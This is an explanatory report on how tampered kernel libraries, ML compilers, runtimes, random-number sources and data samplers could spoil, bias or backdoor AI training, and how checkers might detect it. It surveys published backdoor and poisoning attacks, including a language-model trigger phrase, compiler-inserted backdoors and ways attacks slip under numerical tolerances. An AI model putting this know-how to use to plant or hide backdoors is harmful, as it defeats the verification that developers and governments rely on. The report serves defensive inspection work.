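# Tampering through kernel libraries and machine learning compilers in AI training, and how to check for it

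## The software between a training script and the chip

Tampering through kernel libraries and machine learning compilers means modifying the software that turns a neural network's training script into machine instructions, so that the chips compute something other than what the script specifies. The script itself is unchanged, but it relies on several layers of code written by other people, and some of those layers are available only as machine code.

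A *kernel* is a small program that runs on an accelerator chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), and performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication. A *kernel library* is a collection of ready-made kernels. Two important libraries for training are NVIDIA's cuBLAS, for matrix multiplication, and cuDNN, for convolutions, attention and other neural network operations. A *machine learning compiler*, such as XLA or Triton, generates kernels from a model's operations instead of using ready-made ones. Software is *closed-source* when its maker ships only machine code, so users can't read the source code or rebuild the software from it.

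Someone's ability to alter one of these layers unnoticed depends on what passes through the layer and who controls it. So does the way a person checking the stack for a laboratory or several governments would find the change.

### What training computes

A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. Training repeats one step a great many times. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, present a language model whose training outsiders can recompute step by step, and they break training down into a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update. In the forward pass each layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = XW, and the last layer's output yields a single number, the loss L, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The *gradient* gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that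 weight grew. Computing it takes two more multiplications per layer:

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y) and ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ

The *weight update* then moves each weight slightly against its gradient. In the simplest version, W becomes W − η(∂L/∂W), where η is a small number called the learning rate.

Multiplication kernels therefore produce both the network's predictions and the corrections to its weights, so an error in one of these kernels can enter the weights at every training step. Random errors largely cancel over a long run, but a *systematic error*, which consistently points in one direction, accumulates.

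A checker has most reason to fear a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen *trigger*, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests miss this behaviour because they do not contain the trigger. Donaghy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor. That work involved poisoned training data rather than altered arithmetic, but it is a reason not to assume that an intrusion must be large.

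### One multiplication, from Python to machine code

In Python, `a @ b` multiplies two matrices. When a script uses this expression in PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, PyTorch sends the operation to its dispatcher, a lookup table that selects a function according to the operation, the device and the number format. For an NVIDIA chip, the entry for matrix multiplication usually leads to cuBLAS. PyTorch's developers designed the table to be extended. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google plans to connect its TPU accelerator chips through a dispatcher key. An imported package can also register or replace entries.

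For some operations, the table leads to several candidate kernels. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), PyTorch chooses at run time among four interchangeable implementations of attention, an operation central to language models, and their results may not match bit for bit. For convolutions, an optional setting makes cuDNN time several algorithms and keep the fastest, and noise in the timing can change the choice from one run to the next, even on the same machine. The training script therefore doesn't always show which kernel ran.

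Google's JAX framework first records the whole computation in StableHLO, a standard set of about a hundred operations, and then passes it to XLA. According to NVIDIA's map of the stack, JAX calls cuBLAS and cuDNN only through XLA.

OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* works through an example that multiplies two matrices, scales the product by 0.125 and flips its sign. XLA fuses all of this into one kernel. Fusion is its most important optimisation, because the chip no longer has to write intermediate values to main memory and read them back. As a result, someone who records each kernel's inputs and outputs sees only the scaled and negated product, not the original one. The optimisation also changes the number format. The original program does the scaling and negation in a 16-bit format, while the optimised one does them in a 32-bit format and converts back at the end. The change is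 harmless here because 0.125 is a power of two, so scaling by it is normally exact. But even a compiler that nobody has tampered with routinely makes format changes that the script doesn't specify.

For each operation, XLA then either calls a library or generates code. According to OpenXLA, NVIDIA's libraries offer verified speed but often rule out complex fusions. When XLA generates code, it uses LLVM, an open compiler toolkit, for operations such as sums and transpositions, and Triton for fusions that contain a matrix multiplication. In the example, it selects Triton and the tile sizes, which determine how the kernel divides the matrices into blocks. PyTorch's compile mode also generates Triton kernels.

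On NVIDIA chips, the generated code next becomes PTX, a human-readable intermediate language that changes little between chip generations. The program ptxas then translates PTX into SASS, the binary instructions for one particular generation. NVIDIA calls ptxas an assembler, but it also assigns registers, reorders instructions and optimises. It has little choice in how it translates some instructions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the arithmetic inside NVIDIA's chips, found that the PTX instruction for multiplying two small tiles becomes a single SASS instruction. ptxas has much more freedom in translating the loads, loops and additions around it.

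The driver is the last layer of software before the chip. It loads the machine code and has its own PTX compiler. If a library has no machine code for the chip in use, the driver compiles the library's PTX at run time, which is why cuBLAS can run on future chips in most cases, according to NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*. In that case, the chip executes instructions that don't match any shipped file. On the chip, specialised units called Tensor Cores do the multiplication tile by tile and add each product to a running sum.

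### Who can change each layer, and who can read it

The *vendor* writes the libraries, assemblers and drivers. A *packager* bundles them into something a user can install. The *build engineer* chooses versions, compiles code where necessary and sets the options, and the *cluster administrator* runs the machines. Their powers overlap. For example, NVIDIA publishes ready-to-run containers in which the software is already set up to work together, and whoever assembles such a container can influence nearly every layer above the driver. An attacker who takes over a packager's account gains the same influence.

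Administrators can change the arithmetic by setting an environment variable, without editing the training script or any other code. On NVIDIA chips with compute capability 10.0 and 10.3, CUBLAS_EMULATE_SINGLE_PRECISION makes cuBLAS emulate 32-bit multiplication with 16-bit values. It splits each 32-bit value into a sum of three 16-bit values, so each multiplication becomes nine smaller ones. NVIDIA claims the same or better accuracy but says the results do not comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The library's emulation defaults may also change, which would leave no trace in the training script.

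| Layer | What gets settled there | Who can change it | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, JAX | operations, formats, dispatch | script author, packager, build engineer | open |
| XLA for GPUs, Triton | fusion, tile sizes, generated code | packager, build engineer | open |
| CUTLASS | structure of hand-tuned kernels | packager, build engineer | open |
| cuBLAS | choice and content of kernels | NVIDIA, packager; administrator through settings | closed |
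| cuDNN | choice and content of kernels | NVIDIA, packager | closed library, open wrapper |
| NVCC, ptxas | PTX and final instructions | NVIDIA, packager; build engineer through options | closed |
| NVIDIA driver | loading, compilation of PTX at load time | NVIDIA, administrator | partly open |
| XLA for TPUs, TPU runtime | everything below StableHLO | Google | closed as of November 2025 |
| AMD's ROCm | compiler, libraries, runtime | AMD, packager, build engineer | largely open |

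NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* product page lists the library as part of two packages, the CUDA Toolkit, which is for general programming of NVIDIA chips, and another for scientific computing. Neither package includes the library's source code. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper on checkable language model outputs, describes cuBLAS as proprietary and relies on empirical tests of its behaviour instead.

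NVIDIA describes the cuDNN "frontend" as open source and invites contributions, but this label can be misleading because the frontend is only a C++ layer around the library's C interface. Users have to set up a separate backend before it works. The public code shows how a program describes an operation to cuDNN, but not how the kernels carry it out.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of CUTLASS, its collection of C++ templates for building fast matrix multiplications. It distributes NVCC, the compiler that turns such C++ code into PTX, as a binary, though NVCC incorporates parts of the open-source LLVM. NVIDIA has also opened the part of its driver that plugs into Linux, but the libraries above that part, which include the PTX compiler, and the firmware on the chip remain closed.

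Google started XLA, and the version that compiles for GPUs is an open project with NVIDIA among its developers. But Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the TPU version of the compiler, the TPU runtime and the MegaScale code for training across several groups of chips were neither open nor well documented, and that even advanced users could not work out what was going wrong in their programs. This matters to anyone checking for tampering because Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic trains on them as well.

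### Open compilers that end in a closed assembler

The source code for Triton and for XLA for GPUs is public. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology*, part of XLA's output goes to LLVM and part to the Triton compiler. The LLVM part reaches NVIDIA chips through LLVM's NVPTX backend, according to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, and that backend emits PTX, as does Triton. NVCC also compiles kernels built from CUTLASS to PTX. In all of these cases, ptxas or the equivalent compiler inside the driver then compiles the PTX. The usual Triton package includes its own copy of ptxas, which is a closed-source binary.

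An inspector could therefore read all the source code of XLA and Triton, rebuild both, and examine the PTX they produce for each kernel in a training run, but would still have to trust the final translation from PTX to machine code.

AMD publishes the source code of its main mathematical libraries and of the LLVM-based compiler in ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, but the firmware on its chips is closed. Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer who has worked on XLA and Triton, looked for bugs in both AMD's and Nvidia's compilers and described the results in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar 2026). AMD had already fixed five of the bugs he reported, and he could apply those fixes immediately or write his own. He had only a binary of Nvidia's ptxas, so the best he could do about a known bug was to adjust his test generator to stop triggering it. Access to the source likewise makes it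 easier to investigate suspected tampering in AMD's compiler than in ptxas.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a doctored compiler binary can insert a backdoor into a program it compiles, and can doctor every new compiler it builds in the same way, even from clean source code. Reading a program's source code therefore cannot show whether the compiler that built it is trustworthy. Outsiders don't have the source code for ptxas, so they cannot even compile it themselves.

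### Number formats and rounding

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa:

x = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × mantissa

The exponent sets a number's scale, and the mantissa gives its digits. The bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. Badash and colleagues list four formats that appear in training. The last column is calculated from the number of mantissa bits.

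| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value (approx.) | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

BF16 covers the range of FP32 with far fewer digits of precision. Engineers like it for training because values rarely overflow and the chip moves half as many bits. FP8 uses even fewer digits and half as many bits as BF16.

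When a result falls between two numbers that the format can hold, the standard method is to round to the nearer one. The difference is the *rounding error*. For results just above 1, it can reach about 0.004 in BF16 and about 0.06 in FP8. Rounding can erase small weight updates. If a weight equals 1 in BF16 and the update adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Engineers therefore commonly keep a second copy of the weights in FP32.

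Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, the FP16 numbers 65504, −65504 and 1 can add up to either 1 or 0, and both answers follow the rules of FP16 arithmetic. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the chip instead adds −65504 and 1 first, the exact result is −65503, which rounds to −65504 because FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart. Adding 65504 then gives 0.

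Every entry in a matrix product is such a sum. In OpenXLA's example, the matrices share a dimension of 512, so each entry is the sum of 512 terms. The order of addition depends on the tile sizes, on whether the kernel splits the sum among several groups of workers, and on how the Tensor Cores combine terms internally. Engineers choose the first two for speed. The hardware determines the third, and NVIDIA leaves much of it unspecified.

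Badash and colleagues give an example of four terms whose exact sum is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. They found that the two chip generations share the same internal structure, so the cause of this gap is not obvious. Besides the order of addition, the number of rounding steps can change the result. Donaghy and colleagues explain that hardware can compute a × b + c as one fused instruction that rounds once or as two instructions that round twice, and that compilers choose differently for different chips.

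The results of correct kernels therefore often differ in their last digits. Engineers who compare kernels set a *tolerance*, the largest difference from a reference result that a test accepts. An attacker would try to keep a tampered kernel's results within that tolerance so that it passes the test.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A computation is *deterministic* if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is *bitwise reproducible* if it gives the same bits on different machines, including different kinds of chip. Donaghy and colleagues complain that people often conflate the two. The difference matters in an inspection because determinism lets a cluster's owner repeat a result exactly, but an inspector with other hardware needs bitwise reproducibility, which a framework's "deterministic mode" does not provide.

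NVIDIA promises that cuBLAS will give identical bits from run to run only within one toolkit version, on chips with the same architecture and the same number of processor blocks. An ordinary toolkit update may therefore change the bits of a training run even if nobody has done anything wrong. The promise also does not hold when several queues of work run at once, unless the user fixes the library's working memory in one of the ways NVIDIA lists. NVIDIA warns in another manual that the same function on the same inputs may give different bits if the memory layout, the chip architecture or the number of threads changes.

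Gradients are harder to reproduce exactly than the results of forward passes. Three of PyTorch's four attention implementations are non-deterministic by default in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. A global setting makes two of these three deterministic and disables the third, cuDNN's. PyTorch's developers warn that deterministic operations are often slower, and they don't guarantee complete reproducibility across releases or platforms.

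The slowdown from the stronger property is known for at least one operation, summing an array. One of NVIDIA's lower-level libraries offers three levels of reproducibility for it: no guarantee, the same bits on the same GPU, or the same bits on different GPUs. The strictest level sorts numbers into three groups by exponent so that the result doesn't depend on the chip. On an H200, it takes 20% to 30% longer for large arrays. So far, the library offers this choice only for sums of this kind, not for its other algorithms.

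Alves and colleagues measured how much the two properties differ for a whole language model. They fixed the driver, software and settings, ran the same prompts on two machines with H100 chips, and found that all 10,000 runs matched bit for bit. Between an A100 and an H100, no runs matched, although the model's raw scores differed by only about one part in ten million. This was a company's test of its own product, and it covered running a finished model, not training one. In training, each step starts from the weights the last step produced, so small differences can grow. An inspector with the same chips and software can require identical bits, but otherwise has to decide how large a difference to accept.

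## What a tampered library or compiler could do

Any tolerance leaves an attacker some room to do harm, and how much harm is possible depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker may want only to spoil a training run, or may want to bias the resulting model or implant a backdoor in it. These aims require very different amounts of information, and an altered layer can use only the information that reaches it.

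### Spoiling, biasing and implanting

Spoiling a run takes the least information, because a multiplication kernel that returns wrong products does damage whatever the network is for. If the errors are large, the loss stops falling and engineers start looking for the cause. Smaller errors might leave a model that is worse than it should be, and a laboratory could easily blame the data or its own choice of settings. In a joint project of several states, a member might do this to slow the others down. But the errors occur on ordinary inputs, so a checker doesn't have to guess which inputs produce them. It may be enough to compare the kernel's results with those of a *reference implementation*, an independently written version of the same operation.

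A biased model works well overall but is skewed in a way the attacker wants. For example, it might be worse at one language or recommend one company's products more often. Systematic errors shift the weights as they accumulate, but an attacker would have difficulty controlling how. A kernel that always rounded gradients down would shift billions of weights, but nobody could predict how that would change the model's answers.

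Implanting a trigger takes the most information. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a small open language model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then follows nearly every wrong suggestion that comes with the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of test questions correctly, the same as before.

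Here the attacker poisoned the data and did not change the software. An altered library would have to produce the same behaviour from clean data, which contains neither the phrase nor the wrong answers.

### What information reaches a kernel

When PyTorch calls cuBLAS to multiply two matrices, it passes the matrices' memory addresses, dimensions and number formats, along with a few settings. The call doesn't include the layer's name, the text the network is processing, or whether the product belongs to the forward or backward pass.

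By this point the text has become numbers with no fixed meaning. A language model's software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an ID number. It then looks up a list of numbers for each ID, often several thousand numbers long. These lists are weights, so they usually start out random and change during training. The network's layers transform the lists, and later layers also mix in information about neighbouring words. An attacker who alters cuBLAS months before a training run therefore can't know which numbers will represent "Quartz ledger:" when the run starts, let alone halfway through.

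The kernel would also have to produce the right error. With a tampered kernel, the weight update changes W to

W − η(∂L/∂W + E)

where E is the error that the kernel introduces. To teach the model a chosen response to a trigger, E has to point in much the same direction as ∂L\*/∂W, where L\* is the loss on examples that pair the trigger with that response. Computing this gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, with its current weights, on examples that the kernel doesn't have. The right direction also changes as the weights change, so an error worked out in advance would not stay useful for long. A kernel can easily produce an error of a suitable size, but it lacks the information needed to aim it. This is the main obstacle to implanting a chosen behaviour through a kernel library.

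The obstacle is smaller for an attacker who knows the model well. The dimensions of a matrix multiplication can reveal which layer it belongs to. For example, the last layer of a language model has one output for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Training also repeats much the same sequence of calls at every step, so a library that recorded past calls could determine its place in the sequence. If a laboratory starts from published weights instead of random ones, the attacker can also study beforehand which numbers a phrase produces.

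A machine learning compiler can receive far more information than a kernel library. JAX users commonly compile an entire training step as one function, so XLA receives the whole chain of operations from the token IDs to the new weights. A tampered compiler could in principle add operations anywhere in that chain. An extension to the *runtime*, the program that carries out a model's operations, may be able to do something similar, depending on the framework. The last column of the table is inferred from the information available to each layer, and nobody has demonstrated all of it.

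| Altered layer | Information that reaches it | What it could do unaided |
|---|---|---|
| ptxas | the instructions of each kernel and, through them, that kernel's arrays | spoil training, or bias it in an arbitrary direction |
| kernel in cuBLAS or cuDNN | the arrays for one operation, their dimensions and formats | spoil training, or bias it in an arbitrary direction |
| compiler that receives the whole step | every operation from token IDs to new weights | also implant a trigger, at the price of extra code |
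| runtime extension | from one operation's inputs up to all gradients and weights | also implant a trigger, where its access is wide enough |

A tampered library or compiler does not have to contain all the logic for an unwanted behaviour if an accomplice plants examples of that behaviour in the training data. Large training sets contain much material from the open web, so outsiders can get their own examples into them. These examples can be marked with a numerical pattern, which the software can recognise without access to their meaning. If one team checks the data and another checks the software, both can miss an attack split between the two.

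### A compiler that adds a backdoor

An attacker who controls the compiler can change a model's behavior without relying on numerical error. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, an open-source machine learning compiler, to add a hidden test to a model while compiling it. If the input contains a certain pattern, the compiled model gives an output the attacker chose. Otherwise its output doesn't change. They tested this on images and text, and reported that the pattern triggered the chosen output every time and that accuracy on clean inputs did not fall.

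The modified compiler, too, handled numbers rather than words, so Clifford and colleagues defined the trigger as a pattern of repetition, which stays the same no matter which numbers represent which words.

This compiler would pass a comparison of outputs on clean inputs even with a tolerance of zero, because the outputs are identical. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, so no one would find it by chance or by systematic search. The text trigger is weaker, with about 22 bits, or about 4.8 million patterns. It did not occur in a copy of Wikipedia, but a tester who knew the scheme could try every pattern.

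Clifford and colleagues also examined a compiled copy of BERT, an early language model, with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. They judged that inspectors generally could not find the backdoor this way unless they already knew the attack. A checker with an untampered build of the same compiler would have an easier task, because its output should differ from the backdoored program by those 600 lines.

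They also considered a defence that runs every input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise would break this particular trigger, so two very different answers would suggest a backdoor. But the method doubles the computation, and they expected that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

The modified compiler in this experiment adds the backdoor when someone prepares a finished model for use, not during training. The weights stay clean, so anyone who compiles them with an unmodified compiler gets a model without the backdoor. A backdoor that entered the weights during training would be more serious, because every copy of the weights would contain it. Clifford and colleagues note that compilation for training is also open to attack, but they did not test this.

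Clifford and colleagues considered a compiler that receives only part of a model, which brings it closer to the position of a kernel library. If the compiler handles each layer separately, it never has both the original input and the final output, so it can't build a direct path between them. They thought this might stop the attack, but also that a tampered layer could get around this restriction by passing a signal to the next layer in an unimportant part of its output, though they tested neither idea.

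They advised users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. Taken literally, this advice would rule out training on NVIDIA chips.

### Backdoors that depend on honest differences

In other experiments, the attacker controls the model or its inputs and exploits small differences between correct, unmodified compilers, libraries or processors.

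In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured how large these differences are. They ran 100 test inputs through each of three image classifiers, before and after compiling it with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Compiling always changed the outputs, by between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, but never changed the predicted labels. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one, so a prediction changes only when the numerical difference is large enough to reverse the order of the top two scores.

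They then acted as an attacker who publishes a model for others to download and compile. Their attack, DcL-BD, adjusts the model's weights so that the tiny change from compilation makes a hidden trigger work. They tested it on six image classifiers with the same three unmodified compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 100%. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of clean inputs.

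A more selective version of the attack matters most to a checker. Chen and colleagues built a model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler compiled the model for a GPU, but no more often than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. A laboratory could test such a model thoroughly in one of those five settings without learning how it would behave in the sixth. Further training on clean data weakened the original attack but did not fully remove it. In three models, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with roughly 10%, 10% and 1% by chance.

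Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, for triggers that nobody had planted. In 31 of them, they found an image pattern that changed the prediction after compilation at least 80% of the time. However, their search began by adjusting images until the top two scores were almost equal, so that a tiny disturbance could change the prediction. The patterns it found were also fairly large, and nobody chose which label the model would switch to. The result shows that near-ties are fragile in widely used models, but it is not evidence of a hidden purpose in the models or the compiler.

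The chip can be the trigger for a backdoor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can alter a model before its release and knows which chips the victim uses. They modified three image classifiers so that a chosen image, with no special pattern in it, received one label on one NVIDIA GPU and a different label on another. They tested five GPU set-ups, and for nearly every pair, at least 94% of attempts succeeded. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

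One pair of chips resisted the attack, an A100 and another A100 whose capacity was divided among virtual machines. For one of the classifiers, the two produced exactly the same bits, so the attack had no difference to exploit. Bitwise reproducibility, where a laboratory can achieve it, therefore prevents this attack.

The attack has other limits. It worked more than half the time for up to four chosen images in the same model, but failed with more. After a single step of further training on clean data, no more than 6% of the backdoors still worked, so a backdoor of this kind that appeared early in a training run would be unlikely to last to the end.

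An attacker can even leave the model unchanged and craft only the input. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for "Chimera examples", images that the same model labels differently depending on which matrix library it uses. The libraries can give different results because their standard accepts any algorithm whose results are close enough to those of textbook methods and does not fix the order of the additions.

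The researchers compared six libraries in pairs, including cuBLAS, Intel's MKL and the open-source OpenBLAS. Between two CPU libraries, the search succeeded in 9% to 44% of attempts. When one of the pair was cuBLAS, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts on two of the three image collections, and in about a fifth of attempts on the third. They attributed the gap to convolutions, for which PyTorch uses separate code on GPUs. As a defence, they added a little noise to each input, calculated from the input and a secret key. This cut the success rate from 95% to zero for pairs that included cuBLAS on one collection, and to below 1% in the other cases they tested.

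Chimera examples make it harder to check a library for tampering, but they don't help anyone tamper with one. A model can give a carefully chosen image different labels when run with two different libraries, even if neither has been altered, so different labels on such an image don't prove tampering.

In all of these experiments, Chen's and Möller's attackers adjust the weights or the inputs to suit software that they leave unchanged. The concern for a training stack is an attacker who has tampered with a kernel library, and who therefore controls the software but has to work with whatever weights and data the laboratory uses.

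### Tampering while the model trains

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that position and reports that a malicious runtime extension reliably planted backdoors in small image classifiers during training.

In principle, recomputing a training step would have exposed the tampering. If an extension interferes with a step, a clean system that repeats the step from the recorded inputs will produce different weights from the recorded ones. But the checker has to pick a step in which the extension interfered, and the difference must be larger than the checker's tolerance. The record of the inputs must also come from somewhere the extension could not alter, because otherwise it may already include the interference.

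Rahaman and colleagues propose rerunning a sample of steps on an independent backend, but they did not test this. They warn that an allowance for harmless numerical differences could also hide an attack. If the computation is deterministic, a checker with the same type of chip and the same software without the extension can avoid this problem by requiring the results to match bit for bit. Signatures on software packages cannot replace these reruns, because they show which package a laboratory has installed but not what the package does to the numbers when it runs.

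Even this experiment doesn't show what a tampered kernel library could do. A runtime extension can have access to gradients and weights across the network, while a multiplication kernel receives only the arrays for one operation. The interference in the experiment also didn't have to stay within the numerical differences that engineers accept between correct kernels.

No experiment described here implants a chosen behaviour in a language model through errors kept within tolerance. A single query to one preprint repository found no such experiment, and the closest match was the work on chips and image classifiers by Möller and Imgrund's group. A search this limited is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, and it is no evidence that the attack is impossible.

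The nearest case among experiments with rounding differences comes from Chen and colleagues, who also applied DcL-BD to BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. After compilation, the trigger worked 99% of the time. But both models only sorted text into fixed categories, and the attacker was again the model's author. An attacker who tampered with a kernel library would have a harder task, because they would not control the weights and would have to steer a long training run towards a model that writes particular text when a particular phrase appears. The experiments show that differences far below any normal tolerance can decide a model's output once someone has made the weights sensitive to them. It is an open question whether such differences could also make the weights sensitive in the first place.

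### Tampering with no arithmetic error

An attacker might be able to influence training through its random numbers while every calculation is correct, in which case the tolerance for numerical error would not matter. Training needs random numbers to set the initial weights, to shuffle the data and, often, to switch off parts of the network temporarily, and the same software stack supplies them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about what a malicious party can do when entrusted with training a classifier. One applies when checkers can only feed inputs to the finished model and look at its outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. A malicious trainer can modify any model so that it checks its input for a valid signature and changes its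 answer if it finds one. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will turn up such an input. However, TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that an engineer who looked closely at the model's architecture would notice the signature mechanism.

The other result holds even when the checker has the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to learning over random features, a method in which part of the model consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

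Tampering with a source of random numbers has a precedent outside machine learning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor.

The proof does not apply directly to large language models, since ordinary training adjusts their weights instead of leaving a random part fixed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a different theoretical argument for them. For models that take numbers as input, the backdoor's trigger is roughly in the input's least significant digits. Text has no such digits, so the argument for language models assumes a steganographic function, which hides a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning. The argument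 also assumes that the attacker can replace an honest model with a malicious one, which is a greater power than control over random numbers.

In the random-features result, a checker who recomputed the training steps would find nothing wrong, because every step follows correctly from its inputs and the malicious choice is among those inputs. The checker therefore needs to know where the random numbers came from. It helps if several parties jointly choose the *seed*, the starting value from which a generator derives its whole sequence, so that none of them controls it alone. The checker must also be able to run the generator independently, because a tampered generator could produce numbers that don't depend on the seed.

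An attacker could also tamper with the order of the training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) altered the sampler, which picks the examples for each batch, and left the examples and the arithmetic unchanged. Some of the orders they tried lowered accuracy by nearly 80 percentage points, and others by less than 2. An attacker who only wants to spoil a run might therefore need to control just the sampler.

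A malicious ordering of the training data can also plant a trigger, though less dependably. Clifford and colleagues compared published attacks on image classifiers and report an average success rate of 45% for such triggers, ranging from 16% to 91%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean inputs. They give about 93% for an early attack that poisoned the data itself, but caution that the studies used different models and datasets.

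A checker who recomputes one of these steps from the recorded batch will get the recorded weights, because the calculation was correct. To catch a malicious batch order, the checker has to regenerate the whole sequence of batches from the agreed seed and compare it with the sequence the run used.

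## How much bias fits inside accepted numerical error

The amount of bias an attacker can hide depends on engineers' error tolerances and the length of the training run, because a systematic error too small to fail any single test can still become large over many steps.

### The tolerances in use

PyTorch's standard function for comparing two results, assert_close, accepts a result when

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

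Here rtol is a relative tolerance, and atol is a small absolute allowance that matters mostly for values near zero. PyTorch sets a default for each number format. The blogger drisspg (2025) compared the relative tolerances with the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause:

| Format | Default relative tolerance | Largest single rounding error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00000006 | 21.8 |
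| FP16 | 0.001 | 0.00049 | 2.0 |
| BF16 | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 4.1 |

It makes sense for the tolerances to be somewhat larger than a single rounding error, because a kernel that adds up thousands of products rounds many times. But drisspg looked for a derivation of the exact figures and found no better explanation than "vibes". PyTorch's list has no entry for FP8, and formats without an entry get a tolerance of zero, so anyone comparing two correct FP8 kernels has to choose a tolerance.

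The absolute allowance, atol, is 0.00001 for all three formats in the table, and single entries of a gradient can be smaller than that. If the correct entry is 0.000001, the test accepts zero, and it also accepts a value several times as large with the wrong sign. A checker should therefore scale gradients up before testing them with the default settings, or set atol to zero.

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, has a different kind of test. According to the project's download page, PyPI's *Flash Attention*, its developers require the kernel's largest error to be at most twice that of an ordinary PyTorch version, for both outputs and gradients and across several formats and input sizes. This limit adapts to the inputs, but it still leaves room for additional error as large as the ordinary version's, and it ignores whether errors are positive or negative.

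AWS's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines* describes a more elaborate procedure for Amazon's own AI chips. It covers finished models rather than training, and gives typical limits of about 1% for a whole model, 0.5% for four layers and 0.001% for a single operation. Because such limits depend on the weights and inputs, the pass/fail test for a component compares its results in FP32, in BF16 on an ordinary processor, and in BF16 on Amazon's chip. The test treats the FP32 result as correct and checks whether the chip's errors are similar to the ordinary processor's.

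For a component to pass, either the two sets of errors must overlap almost completely, with a score of at least 0.99 out of 1, or the chip's typical error must be no larger than the processor's. The chip's largest error on any input must also be less than five times the processor's, and its overall error on any input less than three times. None of these measures is a signed average, so none directly tests whether the chip's errors tend to go in one direction. The guidelines describe a plot that can reveal a systematic deviation, but by default the test draws it only when a component fails.

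Developers also tend to loosen tolerances when untampered hardware fails the tests. PyTorch's *Fix test_mem_efficient_attention_vs_math_ref_grads tolerance from test_transformers.py* changed a test of attention gradients because it had failed on certain H100, A16 and A40 configurations in NVIDIA's internal testing. The change is reasonable, since a test that rejects correct kernels is useless, but a looser tolerance can also let incorrect kernels pass.

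Comparing the outputs of whole models requires even looser limits. In a PyTorch forum post, *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a user reports that two of PyTorch's attention functions differed by about 0.001 in a model's first layer and by 0.3 to 0.5 in layer 12. This is only an anecdote, and the user could not tell whether the discrepancy was normal rounding or a bug. Still, it illustrates why a checker should compare kernels one at a time, with identical inputs, before differences can grow.

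### Changes in precision that few users noticed

Vendors have changed the arithmetic under existing training scripts before, for speed and in public, and many users did not notice.

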